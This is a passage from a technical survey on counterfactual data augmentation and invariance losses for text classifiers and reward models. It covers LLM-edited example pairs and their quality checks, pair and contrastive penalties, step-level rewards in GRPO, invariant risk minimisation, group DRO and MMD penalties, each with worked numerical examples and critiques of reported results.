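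The pipeline samples examples that contain the highest-scoring bigrams and has a language model edit the premise to reverse the label. For instance, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about two boys jumping on a trampoline, but contradicts the premise once it is edited to put the trampoline inside. Because the edits leave the hypothesis unchanged, the share of "nobody is" examples labelled as contradictions fell from 100% to 50% in the resulting validation set.

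The last step is to balance the training data. Each pass uses the same 14,631 originals and their edited versions, plus 29,262 examples newly sampled from the full dataset. A small classifier trained this way labelled both examples in a test pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Training only on the originals and their edits also gave 81.0% on pairs but lowered accuracy on ordinary examples to 84.1%.

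The fresh examples therefore prevented most of the loss. The gain on pairs is harder to interpret because the 468 test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with how this language model edits premises.

*COBA* makes larger changes. A language model first breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object. For example, "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). The model rewrites the triples that determine the label, keeps those that contain spurious words, shuffles or deletes some of the others, and turns the result back into prose.

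To separate causal words from spurious ones, Jin and colleagues train several classifiers and list the words that matter most to each. Words on most of the lists count as causal, and words on only a few count as spurious. This assumes that different models learn different shortcuts. If every classifier had learned that "horror" predicts a bad review, the method would count "horror" as causal and could edit it out.

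The reported benefit should also be treated with some caution. BERT's accuracy on human-edited film reviews rose from 52.3% to 87.2% with the new data, but the starting figure looks unusually low. In the 2019 study, BERT trained on only 1,707 original reviews scored 82.2% on edited ones. The gain on human-edited inference examples was smaller, from 70.2% to 75.8%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively check the accuracy of the triples or the rebuilt text.

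### Finding the features to edit

A feature that predicts the label in a dataset is only a candidate for editing, because a model trained on that dataset may not use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates the question of whether a feature predicts the label from the question of whether a model uses it. The method prompts a language model with batches of examples, without their labels, to propose shortcuts, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one line checks whether the premise and hypothesis share more than half their words.

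For natural language inference, this produced 625 candidate features. Removing faulty code and duplicates left 172. The researchers then used a statistical test to keep only features that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another, and took the ten best.

The researchers then tested whether trained classifiers used these features. A language model edited each example to remove the feature while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed the removal, and a second language model checked the label. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the feature fell reliably, they concluded that the classifier relied on the feature. Removing the overlap of more than two words, for instance, lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points on average. BERT relied on nine of the ten features, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining,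 relied on six.

The feature with the strongest statistical association was a premise containing a word like "always" or "every" paired with a hypothesis containing "never" or "no". It failed the test on both models, but only 27 distinct edited pairs were available for it. The average fall was 7.4 points, about as large as for some features that passed, so the test probably had too little data to detect the effect.

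*UNMASK* runs the code on the original training set to divide the examples into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation, and uses the groups to reduce the classifier's reliance on each feature. Ravuru and Srivastava left the edits out of training partly because the edits could introduce new artefacts.

They tested the inference classifiers on HANS, a set of examples in which high word overlap often doesn't mean entailment. The best method rebalanced the groups and paired the main classifier with a small one that used only the shortcut features, so the main classifier gained less from learning them. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

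CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, many of which mention an identity such as a religion or race. The measure was accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by identity and label. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. Simple word statistics, filtered by the same statistical test, reached 68.2% with BERT, 3.6 points below the more elaborate search. With the method that had worked well on HANS, a plain list of predictive words reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for *UNMASK*.

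Verification shows that a classifier uses a feature, but not that the feature is spurious. For example, one of the ten features in CivilComments is the presence of insults such as "idiot". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, but the feature may not be spurious, because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to reward models. Its explainer, a language model, compares two responses and names behaviours that may explain why one scored higher. An editor then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Across three reward models, even explanations from explainers trained on the results of such tests passed less than half the time.

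### Cancelling the rewriter's habits

A rewriter asked to change only the sentiment may also correct spelling or tidy the formatting. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore measures all these changes together. To avoid this, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the text a second time to restore the original sentiment, then compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so both should contain the same kinds of incidental changes.

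Suppose a reward model gives a typo-free negative review 3.0 points, adds 0.5 if the review is positive and subtracts 1.0 if it has typos. The original reviews have typos, and the rewriter always fixes them. The true effect of positive sentiment on the score is 0.5.

| Version | Original is negative | Original is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with typos | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| First rewrite, sentiment reversed | 3.5 | 3.0 |
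| Second rewrite, sentiment restored | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Estimated effect, one rewrite | 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 |
| Estimated effect, two rewrites | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 |

With one rewrite, the estimate is three times the true effect for negative originals and has the wrong sign for positive ones. These errors cancel if the dataset has equal numbers of each. If three quarters of the originals are negative, the average estimate is 1.0, twice the true effect. With two rewrites, the estimate is correct for any mixture.

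Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. If the rewriter also put exclamation marks in every positive version, and these raised the score by 0.3 points, the estimate would be 0.8 even with two rewrites. Even when the effects of unintended changes cancel, the rewriter may have understood "positive" differently from what the researcher intended.

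*RATE* changed the sentiment of real responses with a rewriter and then changed it back, but a reward model's scores did not return to their original distribution. The rewriter had evidently changed something besides sentiment. *RATE* uses pairs to measure a reward model, but putting both texts through the rewriter could also help with training pairs, because a model then couldn't identify the edited text by its cleaner spelling.

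### What a pair must pass

Before a pair is fit for training, it should pass four checks:

- **The label is correct.** People or separate language models read the edited text and decide which label applies.
- **The target feature changed.** Code can check for a word or a length, while a change of tone needs a reader or a classifier.
- **Little else changed.** Researchers count the edits or measure how similar the two texts are.
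- **The text is natural.** A judge can assess this, or a language model can measure perplexity, which is lower when the words are more predictable.

Language models are useful but imperfect judges of labels. The judge in *UNMASK* matched the majority human label on 80.3% of 1,350 examples from a set chosen because people often disagreed about them. It did better on actual edits. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the judge had accepted and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 no longer contained the target feature. Five of the six label errors were in the inference examples, where an edit might soften "never" to "rarely".

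The 2025 inference pipeline requires two judges to agree, but one of them is the same language model that wrote the edits and may miss its own mistakes. Both judges are also instructed to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so anything it doesn't mention doesn't exist. Under that rule, a premise about a woman alone on a beach contradicts a hypothesis about her dog. Many annotators would call the pair neutral, so a label that passes this check can still be wrong for another dataset.

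Code is more reliable than a language model for checking simple features. On ten test features, the language-model judge in *UNMASK* agreed with the code 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% of the time when a feature combined two conditions or involved a negation.

Checks for unwanted changes can be very strict. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses versions of a user's request that contain one wrong detail, which the user later corrects. A language model accepts a version only if it differs from the original by one replaced value. Changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends" fails because it adds information, and a limit on relative length excludes other large changes. These checks work for numbers and names but would reject most edits that reverse a film review's verdict, which need changes in several places.

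For looser edits, researchers use graded measures. Howard and colleagues compared several sources of edited film reviews. In their results below, edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, and a higher similarity score means the edited text is closer in meaning to the original.

| Source of the edits | Edit distance | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human editors | 20 | 0.70 | 19.3 |
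| Removing or replacing key words | 8 | 0.81 | 29.1 |
| Antonym swaps | 13 | 0.65 | 65.6 |
| *NeuroCounterfactuals*, neutral opening kept | 48 | 0.46 | 12.7 |
| *NeuroCounterfactuals*, first word kept | 89 | 0.20 | 14.1 |
| New text with no required words | 97 | 0.07 | 4.6 |

No single column is enough to identify a good pair. The most fluent text, in the last row, is almost unrelated to the original. The method with the smallest edits often failed to reverse the sentiment, and this failure can't be detected from a high similarity score, because an unchanged review would score highest.

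Better accuracy after training doesn't show that the pairs are valid. Howard and colleagues read 50 edits from the version that keeps the neutral opening, without seeing the intended labels, and found that only about half had changed the sentiment. Classifiers trained on this version's edits still improved on most tests. Checking pairs one at a time can also miss a shortcut that the edits create together. If an editor turns every entailment into a contradiction by adding "not", each pair may be valid, but a model trained on them can learn to predict contradiction whenever it sees "not".

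## Which loss terms make a model respect paired examples?

Once pairs have passed these checks, the simplest way to use them is to shuffle them into the training set. The usual loss then scores each text separately, and the two members of a pair may never appear in the same batch. A pair penalty compares them directly. Most methods minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{pair}}(\theta).$$

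The task loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The pair penalty grows as the model's behaviour on a pair moves further from the intended behaviour, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some papers write the total loss as $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{pair}}$, so λ = 0.9 gives the penalty nine times the weight of the task loss.

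### Penalising a difference in outputs

A label-preserving edit should leave the output alone, so the natural penalty is the size of the change. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, called this counterfactual logit pairing. The logit *g*(*x*) is the classifier's log-odds, and the penalty is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|g(x) - g(x')\big|,$$

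where *x′* is a copy of *x* that mentions a different identity group.

Suppose a classifier gives "Some people are straight" a 2% probability of being toxic and "Some people are gay" 20%. It classifies both correctly, and their cross-entropy adds up to only 0.24. The logits are −3.9 and −1.4, so the pair penalty is 2.5. Cross-entropy also corrects the model less as predictions improve, because its slope in each logit equals the remaining error (0.02 and 0.20 here), while the slope of the pair penalty stays at λ until the two logits are equal.

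Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the swaps. They then measured how much a swap changed the predicted probability for short, non-toxic comments from another forum.

| Training | Change, trained terms | Change, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Pair penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
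| Pair penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Pair penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Adding the copies barely reduced the effect, while the penalty nearly removed it without making the classifier worse at ranking toxic comments above others. Little of this improvement carried over to terms that were missing from the training swaps. The model had learned to treat these 35 words as interchangeable, which is much narrower than learning to ignore identity.

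Swapping identity terms can change a comment's meaning, as when "That's so gay", which uses the word as an insult, becomes "That's so straight". The model with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged that in 27 of them a swap could change the correct label. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did not solve the problem, because training still pushed the identity terms' internal vectors together and the model also treated them alike in toxic comments. Consistency training for chat models, which compares a prompt with and without an added cue, also requires researchers to decide when the answer should stay the same.

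### Supervising the gradient

For a label-flipping pair the outputs have to differ, and the open question is which features should produce the difference. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, took the answer from the edit itself. Let *x* and *x′* be vectors that represent the two texts, and let *f* be the model's score for the new label. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) points in the direction that raises this score fastest. Gradient supervision penalises the angle between that direction and the edit:

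$$L_{\text{pair}} = 1 - \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert}.$$

In the earlier two-feature example, an edit might move the causal feature from 1 to −1 and leave the spurious feature unchanged, so *x′* − *x* = (−2, 0). A classifier with weights (1/3, 1/3) has a gradient 45 degrees away from the edit, so its penalty is 0.29. A classifier that uses only the causal feature has a penalty of zero. The penalty discourages weight on every feature the editor left unchanged, including any that are causal. It also adds two backward passes per batch.

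The tests used small networks and the human-edited data from 2019. On film reviews, training with the edited versions added as extra data gave 82.0% accuracy on originals and 88.7% on edited versions. Gradient supervision raised these to 83.8% and 91.2%. With randomly matched pairs, accuracy fell to about chance.

The inference results are less convincing. Adding edited examples lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, a dataset from other sources, from 46.0% to 42.4%, and gradient supervision raised it to 46.8%. But gradient supervision with random pairs reached 45.7%, so most of the recovery didn't depend on the pairs being counterfactual.

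### A contrastive loss by hand

Contrastive losses act on a model's internal representation of each text. They pull texts with the same label together and push texts with different labels apart. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, used a standard form. For a text *i*, a same-label text *p* and a set of different-label texts *n*,

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s_{in}/\tau}},$$

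averaged over the choices of *p*. Here *s* is the cosine similarity between two representations, which runs from −1 to 1, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and the starting text, "the pizza was delicious", has a similarity of 0.6 to "we loved the service", 0.9 to its flipped edit ("the pizza was disgusting"), and 0.1 to "the waiter ignored us". The three exponentials are 3.32, 6.05 and 1.22, so the loss is −log(3.32/10.59) = 1.16.

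The flipped edit supplies 57% of the denominator and the complaint about the waiter 12%. The slope of the loss with respect to each of their similarities is that share divided by τ, so training pushes the flipped edit away about five times as hard as the complaint. At τ = 0.1, the ratio would be nearly 3,000. If training moves the similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34.

The weight λ determines whether this improvement is worth a slightly worse fit to the labels. The next table compares three possible outcomes of training under $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{CL}}$, using illustrative values for the cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$. In the last row, the two classes have moved to opposite extremes (similarities of 1, −1 and −1), but the layer that turns representations into labels still performs at chance.

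| Outcome | Cross-entropy | Contrastive loss | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fit, flipped edit still close | 0.10 | 1.16 | **0.10** | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Slightly worse fit, flipped edit far away | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.15 | **0.24** | 0.32 |
| Classes fully separated, labels guessed | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.36 | **0.10** |

At λ = 0 the loss does not depend on how examples are paired, and at λ = 0.9 a useless classifier can still have a low loss. The middle setting gives a lower loss to the outcome a developer would want. Real training may not involve exactly these choices, but Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy similarly rose and then fell as they increased λ from 0.1 to 0.9. The best value for BERT was 0.7 on sentiment and 0.4 on inference.

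### Does the contrastive term add anything to the edits?

Qiu and colleagues added the extra term because cross-entropy on pairs can make a model depend too heavily on the edited words. Let $x_r$ be the edited feature, which changes from 1 to −1, and $x_u$ an unedited feature that equals 1 in both texts. The logits are $w_r + w_u$ for the original and $-w_r + w_u$ for the edit, which has the opposite label. At $w_u = 0$, a small increase in $w_u$ lowers the loss on one text as much as it raises the loss on the other, so the gradient with respect to $w_u$ is zero. Joshi and He found the same weakness in least squares, where an unedited causal feature looks spurious.

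The proposed remedy uses the other texts in the batch. These differ from the starting text in many features, so the contrastive loss compares whole representations. The proof shows that every feature enters the gradient, but not that unedited causal features gain weight. If the batch contains every original along with its edited version, which has the opposite label, an unedited feature is equally common under both labels. The case for the method therefore depends on its results rather than on the proof.

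The experiments isolate the effect of the loss because they train on the same human-edited data with and without it. With cross-entropy alone, BERT averaged 86.3% on four outside sentiment datasets and 52.7% on five outside inference tests. Adding the contrastive term and keeping each pair in one batch raised these averages to 87.7% and 55.6%. Keeping pairs together without the contrastive term gave 86.6% and 53.5%. Across four models, the full method gained between 0.8 and about 2 points on sentiment and between 1 and 3 points on inference.

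Some of that gain is possible without counterfactuals. RoBERTa averaged 87.7% on the sentiment datasets when trained on edited pairs with cross-entropy, and 89.9% with *PairCFR*. It reached 89.3% when trained with a contrastive loss on original reviews and their machine-translated paraphrases, with no counterfactual edits.

In the same study, gradient supervision had mixed results on these larger models. It raised BERT's inference average by 1.5 points over cross-entropy on the edited data, but lowered T5's sentiment average from 88.1% to 86.2%.

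### SALAD

*PairCFR* uses whatever same-label texts are in the batch. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a label-preserving partner and a label-flipped partner for every training text. Its loss resembles that of *C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), which makes both partners by blanking out words. Blanking "boring" in a review removes the evidence for its label, but blanking "the" does not. Training BERT on such triples raised its accuracy on human-edited film reviews from 89.3% to 92.6%, and on edited inference examples from 52.7% to 54.5%.

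*SALAD* identifies causal words by their part of speech. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier, then deleted all words of one part of speech at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points without nouns, 2.5 without adjectives and 0.2 without pronouns. They treated a part of speech as causal if deleting it lowered accuracy by more than one point.

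The method makes the label-preserving partner by replacing randomly chosen non-causal words with a placeholder, eight in a film review and one in an inference example. It chooses the words again on every pass through the data. GPT-4o-mini makes the label-flipped partner by changing a few of the causal words.

This is a crude way to find causes. The placeholders never cover nouns, and some nouns are shortcuts, such as "horror" in the 2019 film reviews. Only the flipped partner can weaken such a shortcut, because it usually keeps the word under the opposite label.

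With *x*⁺ as the label-preserving partner and *x*⁻ as the flipped one, the contrastive part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; d(x,x^+) - d(x,x^-) + m\big),$$

where *d* is the distance between representations, averaged over the texts, and *m* is a margin. Taking one minus similarity as the distance, with a margin of 0.5, the first set of similarities in the pizza example gives 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8. Unlike the loss in *PairCFR*, this one reaches zero, and stops pushing, once the flipped text is farther away than the preserved one by the margin. The weight λ was 0.9 for film reviews and inference, and 0.3 for detecting sexist statements.

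Bae and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 1,707 film reviews, 1,666 inference examples or 2,072 statements labelled sexist or not, and compared *SALAD* with three groups of alternatives. The first group changes the loss, using either *C2L* or a contrastive loss based only on labels. The second contains three methods that add texts with the same label, by changing words at random, having BERT fill in corrupted words, or asking a language model for a paraphrase. The third adds label-flipping edits from people or from GPT-3, including the retrieval-based edits of *CORE*. The table gives accuracy on datasets from other sources.

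| Method | Yelp | SST-2 | Food reviews | Tweets | Sexism | MultiNLI, two hard sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.9 | 79.4 | 95.2 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 73.3 / 74.0 |
| Label-based contrastive loss | 95.3 | 86.2 | 95.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 64.7 / 64.4 |
| *C2L* | 93.2 | 79.9 | 94.3 | 68.9 | 77.9 | 72.2 / 72.7 |
| Random word changes | 95.3 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 70.9 / 71.1 |
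| Corrupted and refilled text | 95.9 | 89.4 | 96.1 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 72.0 / 73.0 |
| Paraphrases | 95.3 | 90.2 | 94.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 73.6 / 74.4 |
| Human edits | 92.2 | 88.7 | 94.3 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 71.7 / 71.5 |
| *CORE* edits | 89.7 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 86.8 | – | 62.6 / 63.0 |
| Other GPT-3 edits | – | – | – | – | – | 68.4 / 67.6 |
| *SALAD* | 95.0 | 92.7 | 95.6 | 85.4 | 83.4 | 74.1 / 74.9 |

On the four sentiment datasets, *SALAD* averaged 92.2%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Random word changes, which involve no counterfactual reasoning, achieved most of that gain, reaching 90.4%. On the outside inference sets, *SALAD* beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than one point. The gain was much larger on human-edited inference examples, where *SALAD* scored 80.9%, ordinary fine-tuning 69.9%, and adding human edits 71.6%. On the edited sexism statements, adding human edits did better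 than *SALAD*, at 91.8% compared with 88.5%.

A second experiment trained models on one of three full sentiment datasets and tested them on another. Over the six combinations, *SALAD* averaged 91.6%, ordinary fine-tuning 89.6% and random word changes 89.9%. The largest gain, from 91.1% to 95.0%, came from training on film reviews and testing on food reviews.

How much the loss itself contributed is harder to determine. When Bae and colleagues trained on GPT's flipped edits with cross-entropy alone, accuracy on outside data was 89.6% for sentiment and 68.8% for inference, against 92.2% and 74.5% for the full method. But the full method also adds the label-preserving partners, and the study did not include training on the same triples without the contrastive term, so *PairCFR*'s smaller gains are the cleaner estimate of the loss's effect.

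### Bounding the loss on texts nobody wrote

The methods so far need someone to produce the pairs first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks*, started from the loss that a model would have if an experimenter had assigned labels at random. In inference datasets, annotators receive a premise *x* and a label *t*, then write a hypothesis $y_t$ to fit. If some kinds of premise come with some labels more often, the model can learn that association. Random assignment among *m* labels would break it, and the loss would be

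$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{y_t\mid x}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x)\big]\right].$$

Most of these hypotheses do not exist, so the researchers derived two upper bounds that a developer can minimise instead. Both bounds assume strong ignorability, which here means the premise contains everything that influenced both the choice of label and the possible hypotheses.

The implicit version adds a penalty on the distance between the representations of premises that received label *t* and those of the other premises. If the two groups have similar representations, the model's loss on the observed group limits how high its loss on the other group can be. This is one of several invariance penalties that don't require paired examples.

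The explicit version has the model write the missing hypothesis. For each example it generates a hypothesis $\tilde{y}_k$ for another label *k*, and a separate classifier scores the fit:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x) + \alpha\big[-\log p_\phi(k \mid x, \tilde{y}_k)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the observed hypothesis. The second, weighted by α, is high when the classifier $p_\phi$ classifies the new hypothesis as not expressing label *k*. Because the classifier was trained on the original data, it may rely on shortcuts in that data. In a simulation with known counterfactuals, the error on the counterfactuals was 5.25 with ordinary training, 4.77 with the explicit method and 4.61 when the classifier was trained on randomised data.

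For natural language inference, the team used these losses to train a generator, added its hypotheses to the dataset and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the expanded dataset. On one dataset, human judges agreed with the intended label for 71% of the explicit method's hypotheses, compared with 47% for a generator with ordinary training. The final classifier improved only slightly. Its accuracy on ANLI, a test built from examples that fool language models, rose from 31.3% to 32.2% with either bound, still below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

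### The same idea as a reward

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has a similar gap in its training signal, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution with the same final answer. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several solutions to a question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a reward for individual reasoning steps and called the result group causal counterfactual policy optimisation.

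The model marks where each step of its solution begins and ends. The method takes the internal vector *u* at the end of a step, adds small random noise δ and compares the distributions over answers, *q*, before and after. The stability score is

$$S_{\text{sta}} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q(u) - q(u+\delta)\rVert^2}{\tau}\right)\right],$$

which is 1 if the noise has no effect. The perturbed vector plays the part of the edited text, but nobody has chosen which feature to change. The noise can disturb causal and spurious features alike, and a model that confidently applies the wrong formula could still score well.

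Stability alone would also reward empty steps. A sentence such as "Let us think about this carefully" may have no bearing on the answer, so disturbing it changes nothing and it earns full marks. A classifier's pair penalty has the same loophole, which the task loss closes by requiring correct labels. Here the reward for the final answer does some of that work, but it can't tell a useful step from filler in the same solution. The method therefore adds an expressiveness score, with a weight of 0.9:

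$$S_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\frac{\lVert u+\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}\right],$$

where ε is a small constant. The intention is to give a low score to steps whose representation fades under noise.

The formula does not seem to do this. The paper scales the noise to the length of *u*, so that the average of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is $a^2\lVert u\rVert^2$ for a fixed *a*. Because the noise has no preferred direction, the average of $\lVert u+\delta\rVert^2$ is $(1+a^2)\lVert u\rVert^2$, and the score is close to 1 + *a*² for every step, whether informative or empty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that both scores contributed to accuracy, but the second is very unlikely to have done so by detecting filler.

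The overall gains were consistent across models. Over six mathematics benchmarks, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 51.3% before this training, 52.4% after GRPO and 55.9% with the added reward. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.6%, 69.6% and 71.8%. Training with the added reward took about a fifth more computation than GRPO.

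## Can a model learn invariance without edited pairs?

Good edited pairs are expensive, and for some features nobody knows how to write them. Developers can sometimes use data they already have instead. If a feature predicts the label well in one hospital's records and less well in another's, that difference suggests the feature does not determine the label. Ordinary fine-tuning pools and shuffles the records, which discards this evidence. Developers can instead record where each example came from (its environment), or the value of a suspected spurious feature, and use that information in the loss.

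### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, looks for features whose best use is the same in every environment. The model consists of a representation Φ and a classifier *w* on top of it, and the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

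where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment *e*. The constraint rules out any representation on which different environments would need different classifiers.

Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, so the practical version replaces them all with a gradient penalty:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

Here *f* is the output of the whole model and *w* is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment.

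Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables. We can read them as the quality of a meal, $X_1$, the diner's satisfaction, *Y*, and the tip she leaves, $X_2$, each measured from its average. Quality has variance σ². Satisfaction equals quality plus noise of variance σ², and the tip equals satisfaction plus noise of variance 1. In one city σ² is 10 and in another it is 20. The best least-squares weights for predicting satisfaction are:

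| Predictors | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 1 | 1 |
| Tip alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Quality and tip together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only a model that uses quality alone has the same weight in both cities. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives a weight of 0.06 to quality and 0.94 to the tip, because the tip is a good predictor. The pooled model's mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for the quality-only model. Suppose a restaurant in the first city replaces tips with a fixed service charge, so that $X_2$ is always 0. The pooled model's error there rises to 18.8, while the quality-only model's error stays at 10.

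For a model $aX_1+bX_2$, the derivative in the penalty works out as

$$2\big[\sigma^2(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\big].$$

With one city, many pairs of weights make this zero. With two, it must be zero at both values of σ², which requires the expression in round brackets to be zero and *b* = 0. Then *a* is 0 or 1, and the ordinary loss is lower at *a* = 1. The pooled model has a total loss of 1.9 and a penalty of 0.69, while the quality-only model has a total loss of 30 and no penalty. The loss plus λ times the penalty is therefore lower for the quality-only model only when λ exceeds about 41.

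Arjovsky and colleagues also coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label better than shape in training. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Shape matched it 75% of the time in all three. A model trained the ordinary way scored 17.1% on the test, and one trained with IRM scored 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% of a model trained on uncoloured images.

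Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses labelled groups differently, by minimising the loss on whichever group has the highest loss: $\min_\theta\max_g \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)]$. With the two cities as groups, it would still put a weight of 0.952 on the tip, so the groups need to separate examples that follow the shortcut from examples that break it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the MultiNLI inference dataset by label and by the presence of a negation word. The smallest of the six groups, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. When BERT was trained until it fitted nearly every example, the loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO barely helped; accuracy on the worst group was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training.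 With early stopping, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%.

### Which independence should the model satisfy?

IRM does not require anyone to name the spurious feature. If we can name it and record its value *Z* for each text, a single dataset may be enough. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) derives the pattern that a counterfactually invariant model's scores would show in unedited data. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

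In the hospital example, the diagnosis causes the record. Suppose 80% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another have the condition. A perfect classifier that ignores each hospital's style will still label 80% of the first hospital's records positive and 20% of the second's. Penalizing that difference would push the classifier towards errors. An invariant classifier's scores should instead be independent of the hospital *within* each diagnosis, so that patients with the condition receive the same distribution of scores at both hospitals.

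Votes on whether a product review is helpful are instead influenced by the text, since readers vote after reading it. Suppose a review counts as helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Every positive review is about a book, no negative review is, and half of each kind are detailed. A model that responds only to detail gives positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores. But among the reviews labelled helpful, every negative one is detailed and only half of the positive ones are. Requiring the model's scores to be independent of sentiment within each label would therefore penalise it, even though it already ignores sentiment.

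The general rule has three cases:

| Causal direction | Source of the link between *Z* and the label | What an invariant model satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Common cause or selection | Scores independent of *Z* within each label |
| Text causes label | Common cause | Scores independent of *Z* overall |
| Text causes label | Selection of examples | Scores independent of *Z* within each label |

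Selection means that a text's chance of entering the dataset depends on both its label and *Z*. The last case also assumes that the link is purely spurious, meaning that once we know *Z* and the part of the text that *Z* does not affect, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label.

It is not always obvious from the task whether the text causes the label or the reverse. Veitch and colleagues treat the label as causing the text in natural language inference, because annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. Preference raters read the text before choosing, so the text causes the label. This matters when developers apply this kind of penalty to reward models.

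### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

To turn an independence into a loss term, Veitch and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. If *s* and *s′* are scores drawn from one group and *t* and *t′* from the other, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(s,s')]+\mathbb{E}[k(t,t')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)],$$

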